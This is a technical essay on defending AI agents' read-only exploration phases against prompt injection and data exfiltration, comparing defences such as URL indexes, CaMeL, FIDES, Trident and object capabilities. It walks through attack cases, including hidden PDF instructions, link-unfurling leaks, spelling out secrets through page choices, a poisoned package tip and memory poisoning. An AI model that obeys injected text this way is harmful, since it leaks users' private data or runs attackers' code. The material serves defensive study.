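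That attack needed all three parts of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the ways to send data out are almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request can be used, even if it only loads an image. An exploration phase limited to read-only tools can therefore still have all three parts.

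A search tool can also leak private data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a September 2025 attack on the note-taking product Notion. The attacker hid instructions in a PDF as white text, telling Notion's agent to put a list of clients and their revenue into a web address. The agent submitted the address to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as queries, and this sent the list to the attacker's server.

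Telling the model to keep secrets does not reliably reduce leaks. In an experiment in *The Framing Gap* (2026), a rule against revealing a secret "in any form" lowered leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% under a rule that named only specific behaviours. A finished product may leak much less than its underlying model. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model used directly through OpenAI's programming interface leaked in up to 100% of trials. The experiment could not establish the cause of this difference.

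Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Silent Egress* that instructions stopped fewer leaks than a program that blocked requests to unapproved sites. Willison argues that users should remove one part of the trifecta, because in security a filter that catches 95% of attacks is a failure. This standard makes sense when an attacker can keep trying until something works, but it is too strict for accidental leaks, where preventing 95% would be a large improvement.

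### Requests without a click

An agent can cause a request without opening a page itself. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord fetch the links people post to show a preview with a title and a picture, which is called unfurling. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that injected text can cause a chatbot to post a link with private data in the address. The chat program then leaks the data when it requests the page to build the preview, even if nobody clicks the link. Developers can turn off previews for the messages their agent posts to Slack.

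PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for security flaws, reported that the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. In May 2026, Willison described a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email loaded images from outside websites, and the image addresses could contain links to the user's private files.

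A harness that checks only the agent's web tool would miss both cases, because other programs send the requests. The harness also has to check the links and images in whatever the agent writes, including its report to the user at the end of the exploration phase.

### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes how ChatGPT guards against leaking private data in web addresses. A list of trusted sites is not enough protection, because many reputable sites have redirects, addresses that send the visitor to another site. If the harness checks only the first site, a link can start on the list and end at the attacker's server. A strict list also blocks so much of the web that users see constant warnings and learn to click through them.

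Trusted sites can also receive stolen data. The default list of trusted sites in Google's programming tool Antigravity included webhook.site, a service where anyone can record incoming requests. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, and researchers showed that injected text could make it upload the user's files to an attacker's account there.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. Its own crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, keeps an index of the addresses it finds on the public web. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, the harness looks it up in this index, and ChatGPT opens the page if the address is listed. Otherwise, the harness either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

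This works because an attacker usually cannot know the secret in advance. An address ending in a particular customer's email is unlikely to be on the public web, and therefore in the index, before the attack. OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent will not quietly leak user-specific data "through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not claim that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

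The same check covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail before this check because the model refuses to follow the instructions. But it also describes a 2025 attack that succeeded in half of tests, which is a good reason to have a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

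### Spelling out a secret with public pages

The agent can still choose which indexed page to open, and that choice can reveal information. Suppose an attacker has 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit. The attacker uses injected text to instruct the agent to spell out a password by opening the page for each character in turn. Every address passes the check, and the attacker reads the password from the server's log.

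OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the link check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to security researcher Johann Rehberger's post on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Rehberger, who described the trick in 2023, notes that an attacker could use thousands of pages instead of 36. One visit would then be enough to leak a short secret. For example, an attacker could publish 10,000 pages, one for each four-digit PIN, and wait for the crawler to index them.

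A similar attack worked on Claude. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that Anthropic let Claude's `web_fetch` tool open only addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a previously fetched page had linked to. Ayush Paul built a site that claimed to need the user's name for a login check and offered one link per letter. Claude revealed its user's name, home city and employer by following links that spelled them out. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

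### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Confinement means preventing a program from passing the information it holds to anyone not authorised to receive it. Lampson wanted this to hold for any program, even one written to leak data.

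A confined program can still leak information when messages and shared files are blocked. In one of Lampson's examples, it needs only permission to read. Some systems don't let anyone write to a file while another program is reading it. The confined program opens a file to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, and the program's owner reads the signal by trying to write to the file. The `SELECT` lock in PostgreSQL could also carry a signal, since a colleague who tries to restructure the orders table can tell whether another transaction is using it.

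Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route that nobody designed for passing information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and the program's owner can decode the changes in speed. The bill for using the program is different because the owner has to receive it. Lampson estimated that even a suitably restricted bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits. A web request is much like the bill, because the site has to receive it in order to answer. OpenAI's index restricts the form of the request, which makes the leak smaller but does not stop it.

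In Lampson's complete solution, the customer determines everything that goes into these channels. For an agent, this means the user, or a program without access to the secrets, would choose the pages in advance. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its amount. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Limiting leakage is therefore often more realistic than eliminating it.

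### A leakage budget

Any claim about a covert channel has to include how much it can carry, as *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues. For page choices, this is easy to work out. Suppose an agent has *k* turns to fetch a page, and each time an observer can distinguish *N* options, counting "no request" as one of them. There are *N* possibilities for the first turn, *N* for the second, and so on, which makes *N*ᵏ possible sequences. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so picking out one of *N*ᵏ takes log₂(*N*ᵏ) bits. The agent's choices can therefore reveal at most

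*k* × log₂ *N* bits.

With *N* = 1,024 options, each choice carries at most 10 bits, so *k* = 20 fetches carry at most 200 bits. This is enough for 25 characters of ordinary text at 8 bits each, or for a 128-bit encryption key, but not for a table of customers. If the agent can write any address, a single request can carry 600 bits in 100 characters from an alphabet of 64. The link check greatly reduces *N*, and a limit on the number of fetches does the same for *k*.

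The number of options an observer can tell apart, *N*, depends on the observer. An attacker with 1,023 indexed pages can distinguish 1,024 options, one for each page and one for no visit to any of them, because a visit to someone else's site looks the same to the attacker as no request. An internet provider sees visits to many sites, but often only their domains.

Rehberger suggests forbidding the agent from visiting the same page twice in a session. If the attacker has 36 pages, this lowers the most that 20 visits can reveal from about 103 bits to 94. With 1,024 pages, it lowers the 200-bit maximum by less than one bit, because the agent would seldom need to repeat a page. Fetching 20 different pages in a random order would lower that maximum further, to about 139 bits, because the attacker could no longer use the order. However, the agent would have to choose all 20 pages before reading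 any of them.

The formula covers only which pages the agent opens and in what order. If an observer can also distinguish four different delays before each request, timing adds up to 2 bits per request, or 40 in total. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng et al., 2026) tested six such channels and found timing the least accurate. With four possibilities, observers decoded it correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the choice of page. A harness can remove most of the timing signal by sending requests at fixed intervals, though this slows the agent somewhat.

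Even a small budget of leaked bits can allow a harmful leak, because one bit is enough to reveal whether a company plans to close a factory. Liang and colleagues also showed how much an attacker can learn from a few well-designed choices. Their attacker adds a reference link to a page that the agent is reading, and the link leads to a site that offers several topics. An agent that wants to know why flu can be more dangerous to children than COVID-19 chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", and then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". From these two clicks, the attacker learns roughly what the user asked.

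On 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, this method recovered the main concepts with an average score of 0.89 out of 1, using about 6.5 choices per question. If each choice had four options, the choices would reveal at most 13 bits per question. The attacker needs so few bits because the topics already narrow down the likely questions. Four existing defences changed the score by less than 0.03, because the requests contained no private text for a filter to find.

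A budget also has to apply for as long as the data stay secret. If the agent gets a new allowance of 200 bits every morning, it can leak 1,000 bits of the same customer list in a five-day week. The harness should therefore count requests across sessions, at least for data that remain sensitive.

### What the defences cost

The most direct way to lower the budget is to need fewer live requests, but each method makes the agent less useful in some way.

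| Method | What outsiders can still learn | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Download a whole collection in advance and search it offline | Who downloaded the collection and when | The copy may be incomplete or out of date |
| Keep a cache of pages the agent has opened | Its first request for each page | Cached pages may be out of date |
| Open only addresses in a public index | Which indexed pages the agent chooses | New and unlisted pages need approval |
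| Finish web research before reading private data | The purpose of the research, but not the private data | The agent cannot look up what the data reveal |
| Disconnect the agent from the network | Nothing from its requests | The agent cannot use live pages or remote databases |

An offline copy works best for documentation, because a manual is small and changes slowly. It is much less useful for news or prices. A cache mainly helps an agent that returns to the same pages, but most research involves pages the agent has not seen before.

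Liang and colleagues tested a defence similar to an offline copy. The harness fetches a fixed number of pages regardless of the private context, and the agent chooses among them locally, where the website cannot see its choice. This reduced the attacker's score from 0.89 to 0.39 without additional work for the model, but the attacker still learns something.

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing requests much more tightly. Injected text can still reach the model, for example in a cached page, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Willison welcomed the mode because its limits do not depend on a model's judgement, but he took its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings do not fully protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode for people at higher risk but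 said it was not for everyone because it made the product less useful.

The shop could get most of this protection with little effort if the developer downloaded the new vendor's manual and then let the agent connect only to the shop's own database. The vendor would learn that someone downloaded the manual, but not what the agent searched for in it or found in the orders table. If the agent encountered a data type that the manual doesn't explain, it could write a question for the developer, who would remove anything confidential before looking it up.

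## How what is read changes what the agent does next

If the developer downloads the vendor's manual in advance, the vendor learns little about the shop, but the manual's text still enters the model's context. The argument for letting reads through therefore depends on its fourth premise, that what the agent reads cannot cause harm later. This premise is the hardest to defend, because reads are meant to influence what the agent does. The test for an effect-free read doesn't count such changes, so an exploration phase can pass it, write nothing, and still produce a plan that an attacker influenced.

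### From a poisoned page to an approved plan

Suppose the vendor's documentation site lets customers post tips below each page, and an attacker has posted one below the page on importing large tables. In the tip, the attacker warns that imports often fail on badly formed rows and recommends a free package, `table-precheck`, to find those rows beforehand. The attacker wrote the package, which does check the rows but also sends the database password to the attacker.

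The agent opens the page with a GET request, which changes nothing on the client or the server. The tip is now in the model's context, along with the table definitions and the row counts. The third of nine steps in the agent's plan is to install `table-precheck` and run it on the orders table. The developer finds the step sensible and approves the plan. The harness then ends plan mode and restores the agent's full set of tools, and the agent runs the attacker's code with the production database's connection settings.

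The agent broke no rule of the exploration phase, and the developer saw the harmful step before it ran. Reviewing a plan works much better against a step that looks out of place, such as emailing the customer table to a stranger, than against one that looks like part of the job. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which outside text leads a coding agent to install a relevant but malicious package, and points out that people often follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without checking it either. Instead of installing the package, the agent could write code that imports it and leave the developer to install it when the program fails to compile, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

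An injection can also work without looking like a command. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. The email attack that worked on ChatGPT in half of tests read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. It mentioned, among some ordinary tasks, that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles.

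### Memory that outlasts the session

A new session normally starts with an empty context, which would remove the tip. But many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a file of lessons about a project. Suppose the migration agent adds the note "run `table-precheck` before any import". A month later, a colleague asks the agent to move the customer table. In the new session, the agent never opens the vendor's page, but it loads the note, which now looks like the team's own practice. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Deleting the tip from the vendor's site doesn't remove the agent's copy.

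The plan file is also a kind of memory, and most plan modes let the agent write only to that file. A harness could start the implementation in a fresh session that contains only the approved plan. This would remove the attacker's wording, including any instructions that were left out of the plan, but the third step would remain.

*Trident* (2026) presents an agent design in which, at the start of each task, anything that earlier agent tasks wrote counts as untrusted. The rule also covers less obvious traces. If an agent pays an invoice using the amount given in an email, the resulting account balance becomes untrusted, because whoever wrote the email influenced it. As a result, the agent's own notes save it less work, because it can trust them no more than a stranger's web page.

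### Recognising an injection

The harness could scan everything the agent reads for malicious text, but OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Published success rates can also be misleading. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past twelve recent defences, most of which had been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

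An advantage of training the model to resist injections is that it can still read everything. In a shopping test in *SecPO* (2026), the user wants to replace a pair of running shoes if its rating is below 4.0. A model trained this way found a rating of 3.2, searched for alternatives and bought a better pair within the budget. When there were no attacks, it completed 43 of the benchmark's 60 tasks, as many as the version without this training. The training also made strong attacks it had not covered succeed much less often.

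This kind of training is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist the next attack. It may also do little against the tip about `table-precheck`, which differs from honest advice only in what the package does. The remaining defences limit what outside text can do, whether or not anyone recognises it as malicious. They differ mainly in how much they decide before the agent reads that text.

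### Settling the plan first

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, then carries out that list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss at a fixed address. Malicious text in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it can't add a third call or change the recipient.

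With this pattern, the tip could not add a step to the migration plan, but the agent would have to write the plan before opening the vendor's documentation, so before it knows which data types the new system supports. Xiang and colleagues call fixed plans brittle for this reason. Even without an attack, a missing dependency or an outdated function can stop the agent, and someone debugging a program cannot know in advance which files and logs they will need.

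### Keeping the text away from the planner

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two language models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, the privileged model receives only a placeholder such as `$VAR`, which it can use in a later call. An ordinary program fills in the address when the call runs.

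For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a version in which the quarantined model converts outside documentation into a formal list of functions, with strict limits such as 30 characters for a name. This conversion would probably remove the tip, but it would also remove the vendor's explanations and examples. A warning on the page that very large tables need to be imported in batches would reach the planner only if the format had a field for it.

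CaMeL, a 2025 design, extends the idea by separating control flow (which steps run, and in what order) from data flow (which values pass between them). The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. If a malicious email supplies a new recipient for a confidential file, the interpreter can block the call that would send the file.

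Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. *Trident* reports less favourable results. Without any attack, CaMeL completed 42% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while agents with no defence completed 83% and 87%.

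AgentDojo may make fixed plans look better than they are. Xiang and colleagues write that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions along the way. *Trident* uses a broader count, in which 20 tasks depend on what the agent reads.

### Marking the session as tainted

Information-flow tracking lets the agent read first and restricts it afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label all data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The model's context has a label too. If the context has label *c* and the agent reads data with label *d*, the new label is

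*c*′ = *c* ⊔ *d*,

where T ⊔ T = T and any combination that includes U gives U. One untrusted page is enough to taint the whole context, and it stays tainted. Before a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, the harness checks the label and blocks the action if the context is tainted. The harness doesn't need to determine whether the page contained an attack.

On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent, and none did once the harness enforced the labels. Without attacks, enforcement reduced the share of completed tasks from 99% to 38% in banking and from 93% to 20% in the chat application. The share did not fall in travel, where many tasks use tools that the policy allows even in a tainted context. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it asks, much as an exploring agent reads documentation and plans accordingly.

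Costa and colleagues therefore built FIDES, which combines labels with the dual-model pattern. It hides untrusted data in variables, so the context stays trusted until the planner reads one. If the user wants a calendar event for any meeting request in their inbox, the planner can have the quarantined model check for such a request and return only a yes or no. The policy may let the agent act on this answer, because an attacker can do little with one bit. With labels enforced, FIDES completed 53% of banking tasks and 48% of chat tasks.

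A harness could also ask the user about a forbidden action instead of blocking it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that this allows a fairer comparison with existing products, which usually ask before every consequential action. A harness with labels has to ask only when the context is tainted. The paper's agent, Prudentia, knows the labels and plans around them, which reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

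Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort when the document is trustworthy, but it would be the worst choice for the vendor's page, because it would make the attacker's tip as trusted as the developer's own request, and the agent could install the package without asking.

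### When findings should change the plan

An exploration phase exists so that findings can change the plan, but these defences limit how much untrusted findings can change it. This conflict affects ordinary agents as well as those doing unusual tasks. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that most agents in its field revise their next steps based on what they have just learned.

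*Trident* measures the conflict with a new benchmark, ReplanInject. In 43 of its 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on something the agent must read. In one, a manager has forwarded a caterer's email about a company event, and the user wants the agent to handle the requests in it. The injection is in the same email, so an agent that refuses to read it can't do the task.

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but with GPT-4.1 it failed to complete the task in 1,099 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, the policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

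A design can also let the planner react to events without showing it any details. *Kaer* (2026) does this for teams of agents. When a subtask fails, the planner receives a fixed message from a template and makes a new plan. Kaer was the most secure of the systems tested, but its templates don't tell the planner where a problem occurred. The planner also replanned only after a reported failure. In one task, the first plan missed some of the necessary data sources, but every subtask reported success, so the planner received no signal to revise the plan.

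### Values without actions

A defender of fixed plans can reply that what the agent reads may fill in values without choosing actions. The developer could fix the steps of the migration (export, convert, import) in advance and take only details, such as the maximum batch size, from the vendor's page. This is a good rule for many tasks, and at worst a false batch size would probably make the import fail.

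The rule fails when a value determines what an action does. Suppose the fixed plan includes the step "install the import tool that the vendor recommends". The page supplies only a name, but whoever chooses the name chooses the code that runs on the developer's computer. A web address, a bank account or an SQL statement likewise determines what an action does. These values need their own limits, such as a list of approved packages.

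It also fails when the plan contains branches. An agent that works through a graphical interface needs them because it can't know in advance what will appear on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner writes out the possible branches beforehand, and another model looks at the screen to decide which one applies. An attacker can't add a branch but can influence which one is chosen (branch steering), for example by disguising a malicious advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expects to close.

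Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that branch steering worked in 87.8% of tests against the CaMeL version, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent. Fixing the plan gave almost no protection against this attack. Their design, COBRA, also fixes in advance which inputs and destinations each branch may use. No attack succeeded against it, and it kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. These results come from a benchmark built for this attack, and the method requires someone to know the acceptable destinations before the agent starts.

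### Measuring the influence of untrusted text

The Trident design lets untrusted text change the plan but limits how much. The planning model never reads the text. It sends questions to a second model, which reads the text and must choose from a fixed set of answers. A third model writes the permissions from the user's request and receives no information about what the text contains. Ordinary software checks every step.

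The planner might ask whether the caterer's email contains an invoice, which has two possible answers, and which of three known suppliers sent it. The answers carry 1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 2.6 bits. The calculation is the same as for the leakage budget on web requests, except that the information flows from the attacker to the agent. If the harness allows β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback about whether calls succeeded, the attacker can choose among at most

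2^(β + σ)

different courses of action, with everything else held fixed. With a budget of zero, the attacker cannot influence the course of action at all.

The percentages in the table compare the designs on ReplanInject when every task contains an attack. They are for the worst case, in which the user grants every request for approval.

| Design | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, Sonnet 4.5 |
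|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 12.9 |
| CaMeL | 9.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6 | 75.2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Trident | 54.2 | 64.4 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The bit budgets contributed little to Trident's results because they were set too high in the tests to have any effect. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, and even 19 bits can distinguish between more than 500,000 courses of action. The protection came from hiding the text, restricting permissions and asking the user.

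Trident's security therefore depends on how carefully users read the requests. If they reject every request that shows the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack succeeds. But the agent makes about one request per task, and fewer than one in ten shows an attack. People who mostly see harmless requests may stop reading them, as Anthropic suspects many Claude Code users have.

Trident also does worst on the tasks that most resemble open-ended exploration, the 18 in which the choice of actions depends on the text. It completed 22% to 41% of them, depending on the model. Better models may improve this. In a sample of 48 failed runs, only one failed because the planner needed text that was hidden from it, while most of the others involved poor choices or wrong answers by the models.

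The tests used older models because the newest ones resist the standard attacks. Even Sonnet 4.5, with no added defence, resisted every attack on AgentDojo, but 12.9% of attacks on ReplanInject succeeded against it. Injections seem harder to resist when the task requires the agent to act on the text that contains them.

### Isolated planning and poisoned tool descriptions

An agent that plans before reading any web page has still read its tool descriptions, which MCP servers supply at the start. FIDES, for example, assumes these descriptions are trustworthy. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit them, using the example of a user who wants to transfer money between two accounts. The description of a backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address first. The agent may then call the email tool, which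 is harmless in itself, without using the backup tool.

The paper's defence, Tool-Guard, uses "isolated planning". Before each tool call runs, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether its inputs come from the user or from earlier results. If the email call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves the email tool to a separate list. From then on, it prompts the planner twice at each step, once with each list, so the backup tool's description can no longer influence how the agent uses email. The agent can still send an email if the task requires one.

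On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this defence reduced successful attacks from 10.3% to zero, but tasks took about 3.7 times as long. Automated attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded at most 2.1% of the time. The checks seem to prevent most of the attacks, because in a further test with GPT-4o they stopped as many on their own as they did with the separate lists. The lists raised the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 56% to 72%.

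Tool-Guard protects against poisoned descriptions but not against poisoned pages. The instruction to install `table-precheck` would probably pass both checks, because the step fits the migration and the name comes from an earlier result.

### A machine-checked definition

Benchmarks can show that particular attacks fail, but a proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. A proof needs a definition of security, and noninterference, which requires that private data not affect what outsiders see, is too strict here. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's free times. Its replies depend on private data, so it violates noninterference even though it is doing its job.

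Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also learn from the reference agent, perhaps by sending a different message. An injection that makes the agent send the user's free times doesn't violate this condition, because a genuine meeting request would make the reference agent send them too. The agent is not relatively secure if an injection makes it send a password reset code, because no message would make the reference agent do that.

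Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that a simple rule is enough for this kind of security. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness must withdraw every tool that an injection could call, and must never give those tools back. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model doesn't use the secrets to decide when to obey. If the harness withdraws the tools even one step after the first untrusted read, an injection can call them in between.

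Plan mode follows the first half of this rule but breaks the second. It withdraws the editing tools before the agent reads anything, but returns them once the user approves the plan, while the untrusted text is still in the context. Dongol proved that an agent with a similar flaw, which regains its email tool while an old message is still in its context, leaks. The safe alternative is to return the tools only in a fresh session, after clearing everything the model retained from untrusted text. Keeping notes between sessions violates this condition, as does keeping a plan the agent wrote after reading the vendor's page.

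Dongol also found that approving an exact call is safer than approving a tool, because an injection can use a general approval before the planned call does. After the developer approves the migration plan, the harness could allow only the exact commands in it. This would stop the agent from running any others, but it would still install `table-precheck`, because that command is in the plan.

The proofs cover leaks but not other harmful actions, such as deleting a table. They also require the plan to exist before the agent reads untrusted text, because otherwise the reference agent has no plan to follow. Dongol's definition can therefore apply to carrying out a finished plan, but not to the exploration that produced it.

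The developer still has to judge the plan, and the harness can make that easier by showing where each part came from. Trident's approval requests already mark every input as trusted or untrusted. If the migration plan showed that the third step was suggested in a customer's comment, the developer would have a reason to look up the package before installing it.

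## Object capabilities and read-only authority

Dongol's rule requires the harness to withdraw every tool that an injection could call before the agent reads untrusted text. This is hard with an ordinary shell, a single tool that can act on any file the agent names. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have worked on systems in which a program can act only on things it has received a reference to. If every reference an exploring agent receives is read-only, an injection can still change what the agent attempts, but the agent has no reference that lets it write.

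### The confused deputy

Most operating systems rely on ambient authority, the power a program has just because it runs as a certain user. To open a file on Unix, a program gives only the file's name, and the system checks whether that user may open it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares this to a world without keys, in which doors open for the right people.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" set in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler in a folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operating system let it write to any file in the folder. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

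The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one applied to each file. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a command to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

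Hardy's solution was to give the compiler references to files instead of file names. The company supplies a reference to the statistics file, and the customer supplies one to the output file. A customer who cannot write to the billing file has no reference that would let the compiler write to it.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes prompt injection in coding agents as a confused-deputy problem. The harness uses the user's privileges on whatever names the model chooses. This can do harm even if the agent only reads. If a comment in the shop's code leads the agent to request the developer's private key file, a harness that runs `cat` as the developer will print it.

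### Passing references instead of names

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, show the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command passes two file names to `cp`, which has to open the files itself and so needs access to every file the user might name. In the second, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files. `cat` needs no other access, although Unix still runs it with the user's full authority.

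In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the privileges its task requires. The principle barely restricts `cp`, because its task could require any file. Passing `cp` references to specific files instead of file names greatly reduces the privileges it needs.

The term "capability" comes from a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. According to Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, they defined it as an object's name paired with a set of access rights. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, builds on their design. In Miller's object-capability model, a capability is a reference that identifies an object, gives permission to use it and provides the means of using it, all inseparably. Objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references, and a program can get a reference in only four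 ways:

- **Initial conditions:** the program already has the reference when the system starts.
- **Parenthood:** the program creates the object, and at first has the only reference to it.
- **Endowment:** the program's creator has the reference and includes it when creating the program.
- **Introduction:** another program, which has references to both the program and the object, sends the program a copy.

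A harness that has a reference to the repository can give an agent a reference when creating it (endowment) or send one later (introduction). The agent cannot get a reference by guessing a file's name. If two groups of objects have no references between them, they can never become connected, because no object can introduce them. Capability systems use this property to address the part of Lampson's confinement problem that concerns ordinary messages.

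*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capabilities and ordinary access lists are fundamentally different. Textbooks often present them as two ways of storing the same table of who may use what, but Miller and colleagues object that such a table omits how rights change over time. Even with capabilities, an agent that holds references to both customer records and the web can follow an injected instruction to send the records out.

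### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes permission, which covers what a program can do directly, from authority, which also covers what it can bring about through other programs. If Bob lacks permission to write to a file, but Alice writes whatever he asks to it, Bob still has the authority to write to the file.

An agent with only read permissions can therefore still have the authority to change things. For instance, when Gemini CLI runs unattended, nobody reviews the exploring agent's plan, so the agent has the authority to cause any change that the harness will carry out from that plan.

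Suppose *A* is the set of changes that an agent could ever bring about. Nobody can calculate *A* exactly in general, because it depends on how every program involved will behave. Miller therefore uses larger sets that are easier to find. Let *T* contain every change that would be possible if all programs did whatever their references allow. Let *B* be a smaller set that also takes into account the known behaviour of some trusted programs. Then

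*A* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *T*.

If deleting an order is not in *B*, it is not in *A* either, so the agent cannot cause it. The same holds for *T*, but *T* usually contains too much to be useful. For example, a read-only wrapper around a folder needs a reference to the real, writable folder. *T* includes writing to the folder, because a differently written wrapper could pass that reference to the agent. Someone has to examine the wrapper's code to rule this out.

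### A read-only folder that gives out writable files

Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. Suppose the harness has a reference to the shop's repository, a folder with four operations. `list` returns the names of its contents, `get` returns a file or subfolder, and `create` and `delete` change the folder. A simple wrapper for the exploring agent leaves out the last two:

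```
readOnlyFolder(folder):
    return an object with
        list()     -> folder.list()
        get(name)  -> folder.get(name)
```

The agent cannot create or delete files through this wrapper, but it can still change them:

```
repo = readOnlyFolder(realRepo)
file = repo.get("settings.conf")
file.write("...")        # this works
```

The wrapper restricts the folder, but `get` returns the original file along with its `write` operation. The repair is to wrap everything that comes out as well:

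```
readOnly(x):
    if x is data:      return x
    if x is a file:    return an object with
        read()     -> x.read()
    if x is a folder:  return an object with
        list()     -> x.list()
        get(name)  -> readOnly(x.get(name))
    otherwise:         refuse
```

Files that the agent gets from this version are read-only, and so are subfolders at any depth. This is called transitive read-only access. The last line matters because a folder can also contain things that the wrapper has no safe version of, such as the socket that controls Docker.

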